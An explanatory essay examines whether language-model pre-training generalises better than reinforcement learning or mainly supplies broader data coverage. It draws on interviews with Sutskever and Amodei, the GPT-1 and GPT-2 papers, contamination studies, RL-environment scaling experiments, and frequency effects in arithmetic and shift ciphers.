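# Does pre-training generalise better than reinforcement learning, or does it mainly supply more and broader data?

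## The question and the background it needs

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Developers train it in two main stages. In pre-training, it learns to make these predictions on a very large and varied body of text, much of it from the web. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks, and a training program adjusts it according to the reward each attempt earns. Models tend to be passable at many kinds of task after pre-training, and very strong after RL at the kinds they practised. Researchers disagree about the reason. Pre-training may teach in a way that carries over better to new tasks, or web text may already contain something close to most tasks people would set, so that a model trained on it rarely meets anything new.

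In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, an interview of 25 November 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put a version of the data explanation to Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later Safe Superintelligence. Patel compared pre-training to 10,000 hours of practice that the model gets for free, because the practice material is already somewhere in the text. He said that maybe Sutskever was suggesting that pre-training yields little generalisation, meaning success on tasks unlike any in the training, and that maybe it just has a great deal of data and is "not necessarily generalizing better than RL".

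Sutskever neither agreed nor disagreed. He named two strengths of pre-training: the data is plentiful, and nobody has to think hard about what to include, since ordinary text contains much of what people do and think. He also said that pre-training is very difficult to reason about because it is so hard to understand how a model relies on its data. A model might make a mistake, he said, because something happened to have less "support" in the text. He conceded that this term was loose but did not elaborate. A plainer word is coverage, meaning how much of what a task needs was in the training data.

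The answer affects what developers should do next. If pre-training generalises better because its data is broader, they can broaden RL by building more tasks with greater variety. If next-token prediction itself teaches more transferable skills, extra RL tasks will close only part of the gap in generalisation.

### What a model learns from at each stage

Pre-training teaches a model to predict text one token at a time. Suppose a passage begins "The sky is". The model gives a probability to each of the roughly 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary. The training program compares this prediction with the actual next token, "blue", and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers inside it that training can change) to make "blue" more probable. Then it does the same for the following token. Nobody has to write questions or mark answers, because the text already contains the correct next token. The model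 at the end of this stage is called the base model. Developers judge it by its pre-training loss, or log-perplexity, which measures how badly, on average, it predicts the next token in text kept out of training.

RL trains a model on whole attempts at a task. A developer builds an RL environment, which is a task or family of tasks with a way of scoring attempts. The model then produces an attempt, which by Sutskever's account may take thousands or hundreds of thousands of steps, and a grader checks the result, for example by testing the code or checking the final number. Training then makes the steps of a successful attempt more likely and those of a failed attempt less likely. In the simplest form of RL, the model learns nothing until the attempt is over.

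Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has features of both pre-training and RL. People choose or write example answers, and the model learns to predict them token by token, as in pre-training. SFT and RL make up most of post-training, which is all the training that comes after the base model.

Shortly before the interview, Patel worked out in an essay called *Thinking through how pretraining vs RL learn* how much a model can learn from one example under each method. If the model currently gives the right answer probability p, showing it that answer supplies −log₂ p bits of information. Telling it only whether its own guess was right supplies at most −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits. In Patel's example, an untrained model gives the right answer, "blue", a probability of 0.001%. Showing it "blue" supplies about 17 bits, while grading its guess supplies less than 0.0002 bits because the grade is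 almost certain to be "wrong". At p = 50%, each method supplies one bit.

RL is close to useless on a model that knows nothing, so developers run it on a base model that already succeeds some of the time. This complicates the debate, because "RL" nearly always means pre-training followed by RL, and a skill that appears afterwards may come from either stage or both.

The bit counts also make RL look weaker than it is. In *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), the AI researcher Beren Millidge points out that RL, unlike pre-training, often takes a model from barely managing a task to near-perfection within a few hundred to a few thousand training steps. His explanation is that pre-training supplies a lot of information about every token, most of which has little to do with whether the model succeeds at a given task, while the small amount of information from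 RL is all about success. He concedes that this small amount can only move a model a short way, so the base model must already be close to having the skill.

Pre-training and RL also differ in how their data is chosen. Sutskever said that in pre-training, the answer to which data to use was "everything". In RL somebody has to decide, and he had heard that all the companies have teams that produce new environments and add them to the mix. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, described a supply chain of firms that build environments for chosen skills, such as navigating a web browser or making financial models in Excel. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, reported that to teach a model to use banking websites, staff at the data company Scale AI must build out almost every conceivable step a user could take. SemiAnalysis'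 *RL Environments and RL for Science* notes that RL has no ready-made equivalent of the web and that most tasks are built from scratch.

In 2025, RL datasets were far smaller than pre-training corpora. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, estimated that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was trained on roughly 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, these would take a person about six years of continuous work. Writing out the 300 billion tokens used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, would take a person tens of thousands of years. Cen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Webscale-RL*, also described RL datasets as orders of magnitude smaller and less diverse than pre-training corpora. Laboratories have since built many more RL environments, so these figures probably overstate the present gap.

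"Nobody has to choose" needs some qualification too. Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, notes that removing repeated passages, cookie notices, placeholder text and the like from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, cut it from 6.1 terabytes to 750 gigabytes. That is a form of selection, but it mostly removes rubbish and leaves the mix of skills to whatever people happened to write. Developers now go further. In *The Base Model is Dead*, Singh (2026), who leads pre-training at Arcee AI, describes how they alter pre-training recipes to teach what later RL on reasoning and software will need, so Sutskever's contrast fits the models of 2020 better than those of 2026.

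Pre-training and RL differ in the training signal, the amount and variety of training material, who selects that material, and the state of the model when training begins. Comparing a broad base model with a narrow RL-trained skill changes all of these at once.

### Why models do better on tests than in use

Patel made his suggestion in a conversation about a different puzzle. Models score very well on hard tests, yet their economic effect seemed to Sutskever to lag far behind. He gave the example of a programmer who asks a model to fix a bug. The model apologises and introduces a second bug. When the programmer asks it to fix that one, it apologises again and brings back the first.

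Sutskever offered two explanations. The first, which he called the more whimsical, is that RL makes models too single-minded, so they fail at basic things even as they improve at others. The second is that the people who build RL environments take inspiration from published tests, perhaps without intending to, because companies want a new model to look good on those tests at release. The model then gets extensive practice at tasks close to the tests and much less at what its users want.

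Other papers describe the same mismatch but not the motive. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) say that post-training on curated task suites inevitably leaves a gap between training conditions and conditions of use. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, a study from Meta, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) begin by observing that developers often post-train agents on a narrow set of environments and then deploy them across far broader domains.

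Test-inspired practice would not by itself explain why models do poorly in real use, though. If skill at competition problems carried over to ordinary programming, it would hardly matter where the environments came from. Sutskever made the same point, saying that the explanation works in combination with models' inadequate generalisation. Patel saw two ways to respond. Developers could keep adding environments, to cover tasteful software as well as contest problems, or they could look for a method by which practice in one environment improves performance in others.

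Sutskever answered with an analogy about two students of competitive programming. One decides to be the best, practises for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem and memorises every technique. The other thinks the subject is cool, practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does really well. Patel said the second student would have the better career. Sutskever agreed and said that today's models are like the first student, but even more so, because developers gather every competitive programming problem ever set and then generate variations to train on as well.

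The analogy is persuasive about RL but does not address pre-training. Patel noticed this and asked what the 100-hour student had been doing beforehand. Sutskever replied that such students have "it", a quality he remembered from a fellow undergraduate. This led to Patel's remark about free practice, which suggested that perhaps pre-training is not a counterpart to "it" and is closer to 10,000 hours spent on everything. Sutskever said he did not think pre-training had a human analogue. His larger complaint applies to both stages. He said that models generalise dramatically worse than people, and that a fifteen-year-old who has seen a tiny fraction of the data knows much less but knows it more deeply.

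### Four positions

In the strict sense, pre-training generalises better if, of two models whose training covered a test equally well, the one that owed its skill to pre-training would do better on whatever remained unfamiliar. Sutskever came closest to claiming this later in the interview, when he remarked that more pre-training makes a model better at everything, more or less uniformly. But a bigger body of text also covers more of everything, so the remark fits equally well with the view that pre-training mainly supplies more and broader data, and he did not present it as a comparison of learning methods. Some researchers hold the opposite view. The 2025 position paper *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* argues that predicting text tends to reinforce memorised patterns, and that reward-based training from the outset would be more likely to lead a model to the general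 procedure, in multiplication for example, than to fragile correlations.

Millidge states the coverage view: "RL does not magically generalize far, but neither does pretraining." He argues that predicting the next token of arbitrary text amounts to training on an enormous collection of slightly different small tasks, so the base model's apparent generalisation is mostly due to the breadth of its training. RL rewards a few kinds of task and gives no signal about the rest, so ability rises sharply on those tasks and stays flat or declines slightly on others.

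Barnett and colleagues also blame narrowness, but they are more hopeful. They compared RL in 2025 to language modelling before GPT-3, when researchers tuned models separately for each job, and predicted that training across thousands of diverse environments would produce models that adapt quickly to entirely new tasks. Their company, Mechanize, was hiring engineers to build such environments, so they had a stake in the prediction. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, takes a similar view. In *We are near the end of the exponential*, he told Patel that it is a "red herring" to treat RL as any different from pre-training in this respect. On this third position, breadth adds to the tasks a model knows and, past some point, also makes it better at unfamiliar ones, whichever method supplied the breadth.

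By June 2026, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel described this as the labs' big research bet. He doubted that it would work everywhere, partly because some tasks are hard to practise in bulk. A thousand copies of a model can work on a thousand identical copies of a software project, but they cannot all practise on the same Amazon checkout page, because Amazon would detect and block them, and building replicas of websites takes a lot of work. Chetan Rane, who heads this work at Scale AI, told Kantrowitz that some generalisation from RL demonstrably happens but that it has "fundamental limitations".

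A fourth position is that pre-training creates abilities, and RL and other techniques draw them out. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues this in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. This position does not compete directly with the other three, because the base model could have acquired those abilities through either broad coverage or real generalisation. But it is a reason not to credit RL with every ability that appears after RL.

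### One score, three unknowns

An invented example helps to separate coverage from generalisation. Divide the tasks in a test into those that training covered and the rest. Let c be the share of covered tasks, a the model's accuracy on those, and g its accuracy on the others. Then:

Score = c·a + (1 − c)·g

A broadly trained model with c = 0.95, a = 0.8 and g = 0.2 scores 0.76 + 0.01 = 0.77. A narrowly trained model with c = 0.10, a = 0.95 and g = 0.3 scores 0.095 + 0.27 = 0.365. The narrow model generalises better, since it solves 30% of unfamiliar tasks against the broad model's 20%, and it is also more accurate on familiar ones. It still gets less than half the score because nine-tenths of the test is unfamiliar to it. It would have to cover about 72% of the test to match the broad model's score.

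In these terms, the claim that pre-training generalises better is about g, and Millidge's claim is about c. Barnett and colleagues expect g to rise as the training tasks become more varied.

A test gives only the score, so a wrong guess about c can make a model look like an excellent generaliser when it isn't. Suppose someone examining the broad model correctly measured a as 0.8 but believed that its training had covered half of the test, when the true share was 95%. To account for the score of 0.77, they would have to conclude that g was 0.74.

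There is also no clean line between covered and uncovered. A training text might contain the exact question, a rewording of it, a similar problem with other numbers, or only the facts needed to work out the answer. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) offers a graded definition. It compares how likely an answer is in the data with how likely the model is to produce it, and counts the answer as missing at level N if the model's probability is at least N times smaller. If an answer appears one time in ten in the data and one time in a thousand from the model, the model's probability is 100 times smaller, so the answer is missing for someone willing to take 50 attempts but not for someone willing to take 200. This ties coverage to pass@k, a common measure of the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct.

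Chen and colleagues prove that next-token prediction tends to give a model good coverage in this sense, and they say that coverage "generalizes". They use the word as learning theory does, to mean doing well on fresh examples from the same source as the training data, whereas the dispute over pre-training and RL is about tasks of a different kind. Their theory also assumes that the data already include good answers to the task at hand, so it doesn't cover cases where they don't. They point out that coverage generally can't be computed, because it depends on the true probability of each answer in the source of the data, which is unknown. It can be computed when a model learns from another model whose probabilities are available.

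Researchers have occasionally measured something like c directly. In *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) searched three popular sets of factual questions for test questions that reappeared, reworded, in the training data. This is a form of contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data. Software could not do the matching reliably, so three annotators compared each of 1,000 test questions per set with up to 50 training questions that had similar answers. In Natural Questions, a set that draws on real search queries, 32.5% of the test questions had a near-duplicate in training.

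T5-11B, a large language model of the time, answered 36.6% of the Natural Questions test correctly. It got 77.2% of the repeated questions right, 22.2% of the new questions whose answers had appeared in training, and 9.4% of those where both question and answer were new. If c covers only the repeated questions, g must be about 17% to produce the overall score. If c also covers new questions with familiar answers, g is 9.4%. A simple program that copied the answer to the most similar training question scored 26.7% overall, slightly above BART, another language model, at 26.5%.

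Lewis and colleagues compared the test only with the roughly 79,000 question-and-answer pairs used to fine-tune the models. Both T5-11B and BART had already been pre-trained on a much larger body of general text, which may have contained the answers to some of the questions counted as new in the study.

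## GPT-1 and GPT-2: from a corpus of books to the open web

The usual historical example of the benefit of broader training data is a pair of OpenAI models, GPT-1 (2018) and GPT-2 (2019). Sutskever and Amodei, who take different positions in their interviews with Patel, both have a connection to this work. Sutskever is an author of both papers, and Amodei is an author of the second.

### Novels, then web pages

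In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained GPT-1 on BooksCorpus, which they describe as more than 7,000 unpublished books in genres including adventure, fantasy and romance. They wanted long stretches of continuous prose, so they passed over another collection of about the same size whose sentences had been shuffled.

In 2026 Amodei remembered this data as "a bunch of fanfiction, I think" and put it at about a billion words. *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (2021), which documents the corpus retrospectively, reports 984,846,357 words, so he was right about the size. The books came from Smashwords, a site where authors publish their own e-books. Of the 11,038 books, only 7,185 are unique and 26% are romances, and there is little non-fiction. The GPT-1 paper does not mention fan fiction, but self-published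 novels are also a narrow range of writing, so the mistake does not weaken his argument.

For GPT-2, Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, wanted text from as many domains as possible. Much of Common Crawl, the obvious source, was unintelligible, so they used people's choices as a filter and collected pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three karma (roughly, net upvotes). The resulting corpus, WebText, drew on 45 million links and contained slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes, after cleaning. They removed Wikipedia because many tests draw on it. Assuming five or six bytes per word, WebText was perhaps seven or eight times as large as GPT-1's corpus of books.

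The model grew more than the corpus did. The team trained models of four sizes on WebText, from 117 million parameters (weights), the same as GPT-1, to 1,542 million for the largest, which they called GPT-2. According to a note in OpenAI's *GPT-2* code repository, the paper's parameter counts contained an error, but the largest model was still more than ten times the size of the smallest.

### What GPT-2 did without task training

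GPT-1 needed further training on labelled examples of each task. Radford, Wu and colleagues skipped that step with GPT-2 and had it continue the text they gave it.

To test reading comprehension, the researchers gave GPT-2 a passage, the conversation about it so far and the prompt "A:". GPT-2 scored 55 on F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answers, while people score about 89. It matched or beat three of four older systems that had trained on more than 127,000 examples, although it often relied on crude rules, such as answering a "who" question with any name from the passage. To get summaries, the researchers added "TL;DR:" after a news article. The summaries averaged 21.4 on a word-overlap measure, barely above the 21.0 for three sentences picked at random, and the average fell to 15.0 without "TL;DR:". GPT-2 answered 4.1% of Natural Questions correctly, while the smallest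 version did no better than the 1.0% of a program that always gave the most common answer to each type of question.

GPT-2 scored 11.5 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, when translating French into English, against 33.5 for the best system that had learned without translated sentence pairs. The score was poor, but it surprised the team because they had deliberately removed non-English pages, and a language detector found only 10 megabytes of French in the 40 gigabytes of training text.

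"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners" attributed GPT-2's ability to attempt tasks to the demonstrations of them in ordinary web text. It includes examples from WebText in which an English writer quotes a French phrase and then translates it. The researchers speculated that a large enough model would learn to perform such tasks to predict the text better. OpenAI also credited the diversity of the dataset when it announced the model. So the paper that people now cite for generalisation already contained the coverage view, that GPT-2 could attempt translation because people on the web translate things in passing.

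### How the team checked for copying

To find out how much test material was in WebText, Radford, Wu and colleagues indexed every run of eight consecutive words in it, ignoring capitals and punctuation. They used a Bloom filter, a compact index that never misses a stored run, and built it to report a false match at most once in 100 million lookups. On average, 3.2% of the eight-word runs in common language-modelling tests also occurred in WebText, compared with 5.9% in the tests' own official training sets.

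Overlap between WebText and the test sets raised GPT-2's scores only slightly. About 15% of the news passages in the reading test were in WebText, and GPT-2 scored about 3 points higher on these, which raised its overall score by a point at most. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, removing every example with any overlap lowered accuracy from 63.2% to 62.9%.

This is good evidence that GPT-2 did not get its scores by copying, but weak evidence about whether WebText covered the same facts in other words. The team listed the 30 Natural Questions that GPT-2 answered most confidently, and the check found none of them in WebText. One of them was who wrote *On the Origin of Species*. WebText may not contain the question's wording, but many web pages name Darwin as the author. Lewis and colleagues' annotators had to match reworded questions by hand, and an index of eight-word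 runs would miss most of those. Radford, Wu and colleagues also called for fuzzier matching.

### Amodei's argument

In February 2026 Patel asked Amodei what the scaling hypothesis was, now that RL had joined pre-training. Amodei said it was the one he had written down in 2017 in "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He said only a few things matter, including the amount of compute, the amount and breadth of the data, the length of training, and an objective that can keep scaling. He counted next-token prediction and RL as such objectives.

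On this view, pre-training and RL look different because RL is at an earlier point in the same history. Models before GPT-2 trained on narrow text, and doing better on that text did not help them much in predicting other kinds. By his account, generalisation began only when the training text covered the internet at large. RL started with mathematics contests, has moved on to code and is now moving to many other tasks, so he expects it to generalise too. He therefore calls the difference a "red herring".

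He also recalled giving a model a list of house sizes and prices during the GPT-2 period. The model continued the pattern, in effect doing a rough linear regression, although he said it had "never seen that exact thing before". That is a claim about g, the accuracy on unfamiliar tasks. But the web contains many property listings, and nobody can tell from the anecdote how unfamiliar the list was.

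The older results also suggest that narrow text can teach a model more than Amodei's account implies. After further training on each task, GPT-1 beat the previous best on 9 of 12 tests, including one built from science exams. When Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues left out pre-training, the average score over eight tests fell from 74.7 to 59.9. Pre-training on a billion words of mostly genre fiction had therefore taught the model a good deal that carried over to other material. The model also had some ability without further training. To classify a film review, the team added the word "very" and checked whether the model then gave "positive" or "negative" the higher probability. Accuracy on probes like this rose steadily during pre-training.

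### Size grew along with breadth

GPT-2 was trained on more and broader text than GPT-1, and the model was over ten times larger. The two papers do not separate the effects of these changes, but comparing the four models trained on WebText shows the effect of model size with breadth held fixed. The table reports perplexity, a way of expressing loss that is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so lower is better.

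| Model | LAMBADA accuracy | Perplexity on newspaper text (Penn Treebank) | Perplexity on Wikipedia text (WikiText-103) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million parameters | 46.0% | 65.9 | 37.5 |
| 345 million | 55.5% | 47.3 | 26.4 |
| 762 million | 60.1% | 40.3 | 22.1 |
| 1,542 million (GPT-2) | 63.2% | 35.8 | 17.5 |
| Best earlier system | 59.2% | 46.5 | 18.3 |

The smallest version of GPT-2, which was the size of GPT-1 but trained on broader text, beat the best earlier system on four of the ten language-modelling measures in the GPT-2 paper. The full-size version, trained on the same text, won on nine, so broad text was not enough by itself. Training a model of GPT-2's full size on novels would show whether broad text was necessary, but neither paper includes that test.

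### Varying the breadth of pre-training data

Researchers have since varied the breadth of the data while keeping the amount of training fixed. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) trained 189 small models on 63 training sets of 100,000 words, each with language data from a different selection of children. Each doubling of the number of children lowered the loss on held-out text by about 0.09 bits per word. The effect on the main grammar test was too small to distinguish from zero.

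A measure of mismatch in word frequencies predicted the loss much better than the number of children did (an R² of 0.930 against 0.673, where 1 is perfect prediction). This fits the coverage view, in which more children help mainly because their combined vocabulary resembles the test's. The researchers caution that these are correlations.

*A foundation model of numerical intelligence with cross-disciplinary generalization* (July 2026) gives better support for transfer, though in numerical data. It compared models of the same size, given the same total amount of training, on 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 data sources. The 20-source model did only about a twentieth of its training on each source, yet on two of them it performed close to a model trained entirely on that source. A single-source model stopped after a twentieth of the training did substantially worse. Training on the other 19 sources must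 have made up most of the difference, which coverage of the test source can't explain. This result doesn't establish whether text behaves the same way.

Too much breadth can also hurt results when training is short. *Facts in Stats* (2025) pre-trained models on artificial text that placed facts in sentence templates, then tested the facts in unfamiliar templates. More diverse training text improved results only when the training budget was large enough, and a moderate level of diversity worked best when it was small.

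### Varying the number of RL environments

In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment that is the closest RL equivalent of moving from books to the web. They wrote 400 environments by hand, such as sorting a list or solving a Sudoku, whose problems get harder as the model improves. They set 50 aside for testing and trained each of four models separately on 1, 4, 16 and 256 of the rest, keeping everything else the same. All four models became more accurate on the 50 unseen environments with each larger collection. Even one environment generates unlimited problems, so the gain has to come from the variety of environments.

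A second experiment started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving on a set of about 136,000 RL problems. Training on all 400 environments raised its average over six outside tests of mathematics, code and logic by 3.37 points in about 1,100 GPU-hours. Continuing with the original problems raised it by 0.49 points in 3,600 GPU-hours. This comparison is harder to interpret, because the model had learned what it could from the original problems and almost any new material might have helped.

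He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, measured how performance improves with more environments, more tasks and more attempts at the same task. They defined loss as the negative logarithm of the success rate and fitted a curve in which the reducible part of the loss shrinks as D^(−α), where D is the amount of one kind of data. On mathematics and code, with a model of 8 billion parameters, α was 0.41 for environments, 0.26 for tasks and 0.11 for attempts. Doubling the number of environments therefore removes about 25% of the reducible loss, compared with about 16% for tasks and 7% for attempts. The environment and task runs used the same number of training updates and almost the same number of tokens. The ordering was the same in all 21 combinations of model, RL algorithm and domain that they tried.

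They then asked what counts as a different environment. A new problem in the same software repository with the same tools helped very little (α of 0.07). Changing the tools or the checking procedure helped more (0.28), and a new repository, app or website helped most (0.44). In one test with a fixed total of 64 environments, models trained on 64 variants of one repository solved 18.0% of problems in repositories absent from training, while models trained on eight variants of each of eight repositories solved 26.1%.

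Breadth also helps without RL. For *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, Szot, Abnar and colleagues at Apple (2026) generated 458,752 tasks across 64 simulated apps. RL on every combination would have taken too much compute, so they used SFT to train 849 models on a stronger model's successful runs. With a budget of 64 to 512 tasks, concentrating them in 8 apps worked best. From about 4,096 tasks, spreading them over all 64 apps was clearly best. *Facts in Stats* showed the same trade-off between diversity and training budget with a different kind of data.

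A better mix brought modest gains. Szot and colleagues compared two recipes at 32,768 tasks. The first used 32 apps with many tasks per app, and the second used 64 apps with fewer tasks per app, more starting databases and more distracting data. On AppWorld, an outside test with its own apps, the second recipe raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 38.4% to 45.0%, but a 27-billion-parameter model's score only from 73.8% to 74.1%. Perhaps pre-training had already given the larger model much of what the extra apps supplied.

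In most smaller comparisons, more variety helps, though in some the benefit levels off. *EnvFactory* (2026) trained models on 50, 75 and 85 environments and found that scores on unfamiliar tools rose but flattened between 75 and 85, possibly because the later environments resembled the earlier ones. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) found that RL on 20,000 synthetic problems from four environments gave better results on out-of-domain mathematics than RL on 25,000 real contest problems, though the two sets differed in source as well as variety.

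These studies support half of Amodei's argument. RL and next-token prediction look alike in that broader training helps on unfamiliar material under both. The studies don't show the change he remembers from GPT-2, when models began to generalise once the data became broad enough. In the fits by He and colleagues, each doubling of the number of environments gives the same fractional improvement across a 32-fold range. These steady gains could come from better transfer, or from a growing chance that some training environment resembles the test. The experiments were small by the standards of the leading companies, with at most a few hundred environments and models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters for the RL, so a change at larger scale remains possible.

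The RL in these experiments started from pre-trained models, as is usual, so some of the apparent transfer from one repository to another may come from what the base model learned about software in pre-training.

### Patel's objection

Patel raised with Amodei a worry he loosely attributed to Richard Sutton, a pioneer of RL. A system with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and specially built environments to learn to use Excel, PowerPoint and a web browser, since people learn these without a separate training course for every program. If developers have to build in the skills one at a time, they may be scaling the wrong thing.

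Amodei agreed that there was a real puzzle but guessed that it would not matter. Models train on trillions of tokens, he said, and no person sees trillions of words. He attributed this to models starting from random weights, whereas evolution has already given the human brain much of its structure. Pre-training and RL therefore fall somewhere between evolution and learning within a lifetime. Once trained, a model can learn quickly from material placed in its context, the text it is currently working on.

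Patel asked why, in that case, companies were still building environments to teach models to use Slack. Amodei, who said he could speak only for his own company, answered that developers gather broad RL data to get generalisation, as they had with pre-training, and "not because we want to cover a specific document or a specific skill".

That explains why Anthropic builds environments, but the evidence that this will work is mostly the analogy with GPT-2. Amodei said that models already generalise substantially from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them, but gave no figures. His concession about sample efficiency matters more for the comparison. If people learn from far less data because evolution gave them a head start, then pre-training falls short of human learning as much as RL does. Patel's objection is then a reason to doubt that either method learns as people do, but it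 gives no reason to think that pre-training generalises better.

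## Arithmetic and ciphers: accuracy and how often something appears in the training text

The experiments on breadth trained new models on more or less varied data. Testing a finished model on varied questions takes less computation. If a model has learned to multiply, it should be about as good at 23 × 18 as at 24 × 18, however often each number occurs in its training text. If it does much better with the more common number, it is probably relying on coverage in the training data. The method works only if researchers can search the training text, or something close to it, and if the rare version of a task is no harder than the common one, which is the more difficult condition to meet.

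### Common and rare numbers

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Its training text, an 800-gigabyte collection called the Pile, is public, so they could count how often each number occurs in it. They showed the model a few solved examples, then asked it to add or multiply two numbers, the first below 100 and the second from 1 to 50. For each task, they compared accuracy on the most frequent tenth of first numbers with accuracy on the least frequent tenth.

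With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9% of the multiplications right. Its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher on the tenth of numbers that appear most often in its training text, the Pile, than on the tenth that appear least often. On addition it got 88.2% right, with a gap of 16.8 points. Accuracy on problems containing 23 and on those containing 24 differed by more than 20 points. Even the rare numbers occur on the order of millions of times in the Pile, so all of them were common in GPT-J's training.

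OpenAI had earlier searched GPT-3's training data for phrases like those in its arithmetic test, found few, and argued that the model was not simply remembering answers. Razeghi and colleagues replied that how often a single number appeared in the training data was enough to predict accuracy, which a search for whole phrases would miss.

They made no causal claim, and the gap could instead arise because numbers that are common in text, such as 10 and 20, are also easy to multiply. The gap did disappear on one task, converting decades to years, but the model only had to add a zero and eventually scored 100%, so no gap was possible.

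Showing that frequency itself matters requires controlling it during training. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) did this in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. They mixed invented tasks into the pre-training text of OLMo models, whose training data is open, and set how often each task appeared. The models had from 4 million to 4 billion parameters, and only the larger ones learned the tasks that were both rare and complex.

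They worked out why in a simpler simulation. A small model learns a little from each example of a rare task, then loses it as training on common tasks overwrites the change. A larger model can fit the common tasks well enough that they stop changing its weights much, so it retains what it learned about the rare task until the next example. Frequency therefore affects what a model learns, but how much exposure is enough depends on the model's size.

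### The same cipher with two shifts

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiments of this kind. Autoregression here means predicting the next word, and the "embers" are traces of that training in tasks that seem unrelated to it. One of the tasks was the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. The same method works for all 25 possible shifts, which makes it possible to separate how common a task is from how hard it is, as Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) explain in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*.

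With a shift of 13, the sentence "Well, if they don't come, so be it." becomes "Jryy, vs gurl qba'g pbzr, fb or vg." You decode it by counting each letter back 13 places, going from A round to Z where necessary, so J becomes W, r becomes e and y becomes l. With a shift of 2, the sentence becomes "Ygnn, kh vjga fqp'v eqog, uq dg kv." Counting back two places turns Y into W, g into e and n into l. If anything, the second version is easier to decode because it takes less counting.

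GPT-4 decoded the first version perfectly. For the second it produced "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it."

OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, so McCoy and colleagues counted shifts in C4, a public collection of web text. They estimated that a shift of 13, which people on web forums use to hide spoilers and puzzle answers, is about 60 times as common in internet text as a shift of 2. They had GPT-4 decode 100 ordinary news sentences under each of the 25 shifts, naming the shift and including an example every time. GPT-4 scored 82% on a shift of 1, 76% on a shift of 3 and about 51% on a shift of 13, the three most common shifts in C4. It scored below 3% on every other shift.

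The order within the top three doesn't match their frequency, since 13 is by far the most common. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may have a different mix of documents from C4.

They built similar pairs from other tasks. The common formula in the table converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, while the rare one has no particular use.

| Task | Common version | GPT-4 accuracy | Rarer version | GPT-4 accuracy |
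|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | Shift of 13 | 51% | Shift of 2 | 2% |
| Apply a formula | (9/5)x + 32 | 33% | (7/5)x + 31 | 0% |
| Make an acronym | First letters | 76% | Second letters | 3% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical | 80% | Reverse alphabetical | 32% |
| Sort numbers | Descending | 80% | Ascending | 82% |

For x = 328, GPT-4 gave the correct Fahrenheit figure, 622.4. For the rare formula it gave 457.6, but the correct answer is 490.2. To rule out awkward answers as the cause, the researchers also chose inputs that made the two sets of answers identical. GPT-4 then scored 44% on the Fahrenheit formula and 0% on the rare one.

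Sorting numbers is a useful control. Mentions of alphabetical order are about 150 times as common in C4 as mentions of reverse alphabetical order, but ascending and descending order are mentioned at similar rates. GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well both ways, so it had no general trouble sorting in reverse.

Results like these favour the coverage explanation. In the earlier formula, GPT-4's accuracy was about 0.7 on familiar shifts (a) and below 0.03 on the others (g). A tester who tried only the three popular shifts would have concluded that GPT-4 could decode shift ciphers about 70% of the time, but its accuracy across all 25 shifts was between 8% and 11%.

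### A missing skill or an unreliable one

However, a model can have the general method and still score much worse on rare shifts than on common ones. Suppose that a model decodes each letter separately and gets 98% of letters right for a common shift and 90% for a rare one. One of the test sentences, "But this time, there may also be another reason", has 38 letters. The model would decode the whole sentence correctly about 46% of the time for the common shift (0.98³⁸) and about 2% of the time for the rare one (0.90³⁸). Those are roughly GPT-4's scores, even though this imaginary model uses the same method for both shifts.

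GPT-4's mistakes don't always look like that. Given the same sentence with a shift of 8, it answered "Say what you, think and then be silent", which shares almost nothing with the right answer. For that shift, it seems to have guessed a plausible sentence.

But a second result suggests that GPT-4 has a partly working method. When McCoy and colleagues kept the shift at 13, so that the cipher was equally common, and changed the sentences, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 51% on natural sentences to 13% on improbable strings of words. They attribute this to the model falling back on what people usually write when it is uncertain about the decoding, which helps when the answer is an ordinary sentence and hurts otherwise. They claimed only that rare tasks are harder for language models, and they mostly asked for answers without step-by-step working.

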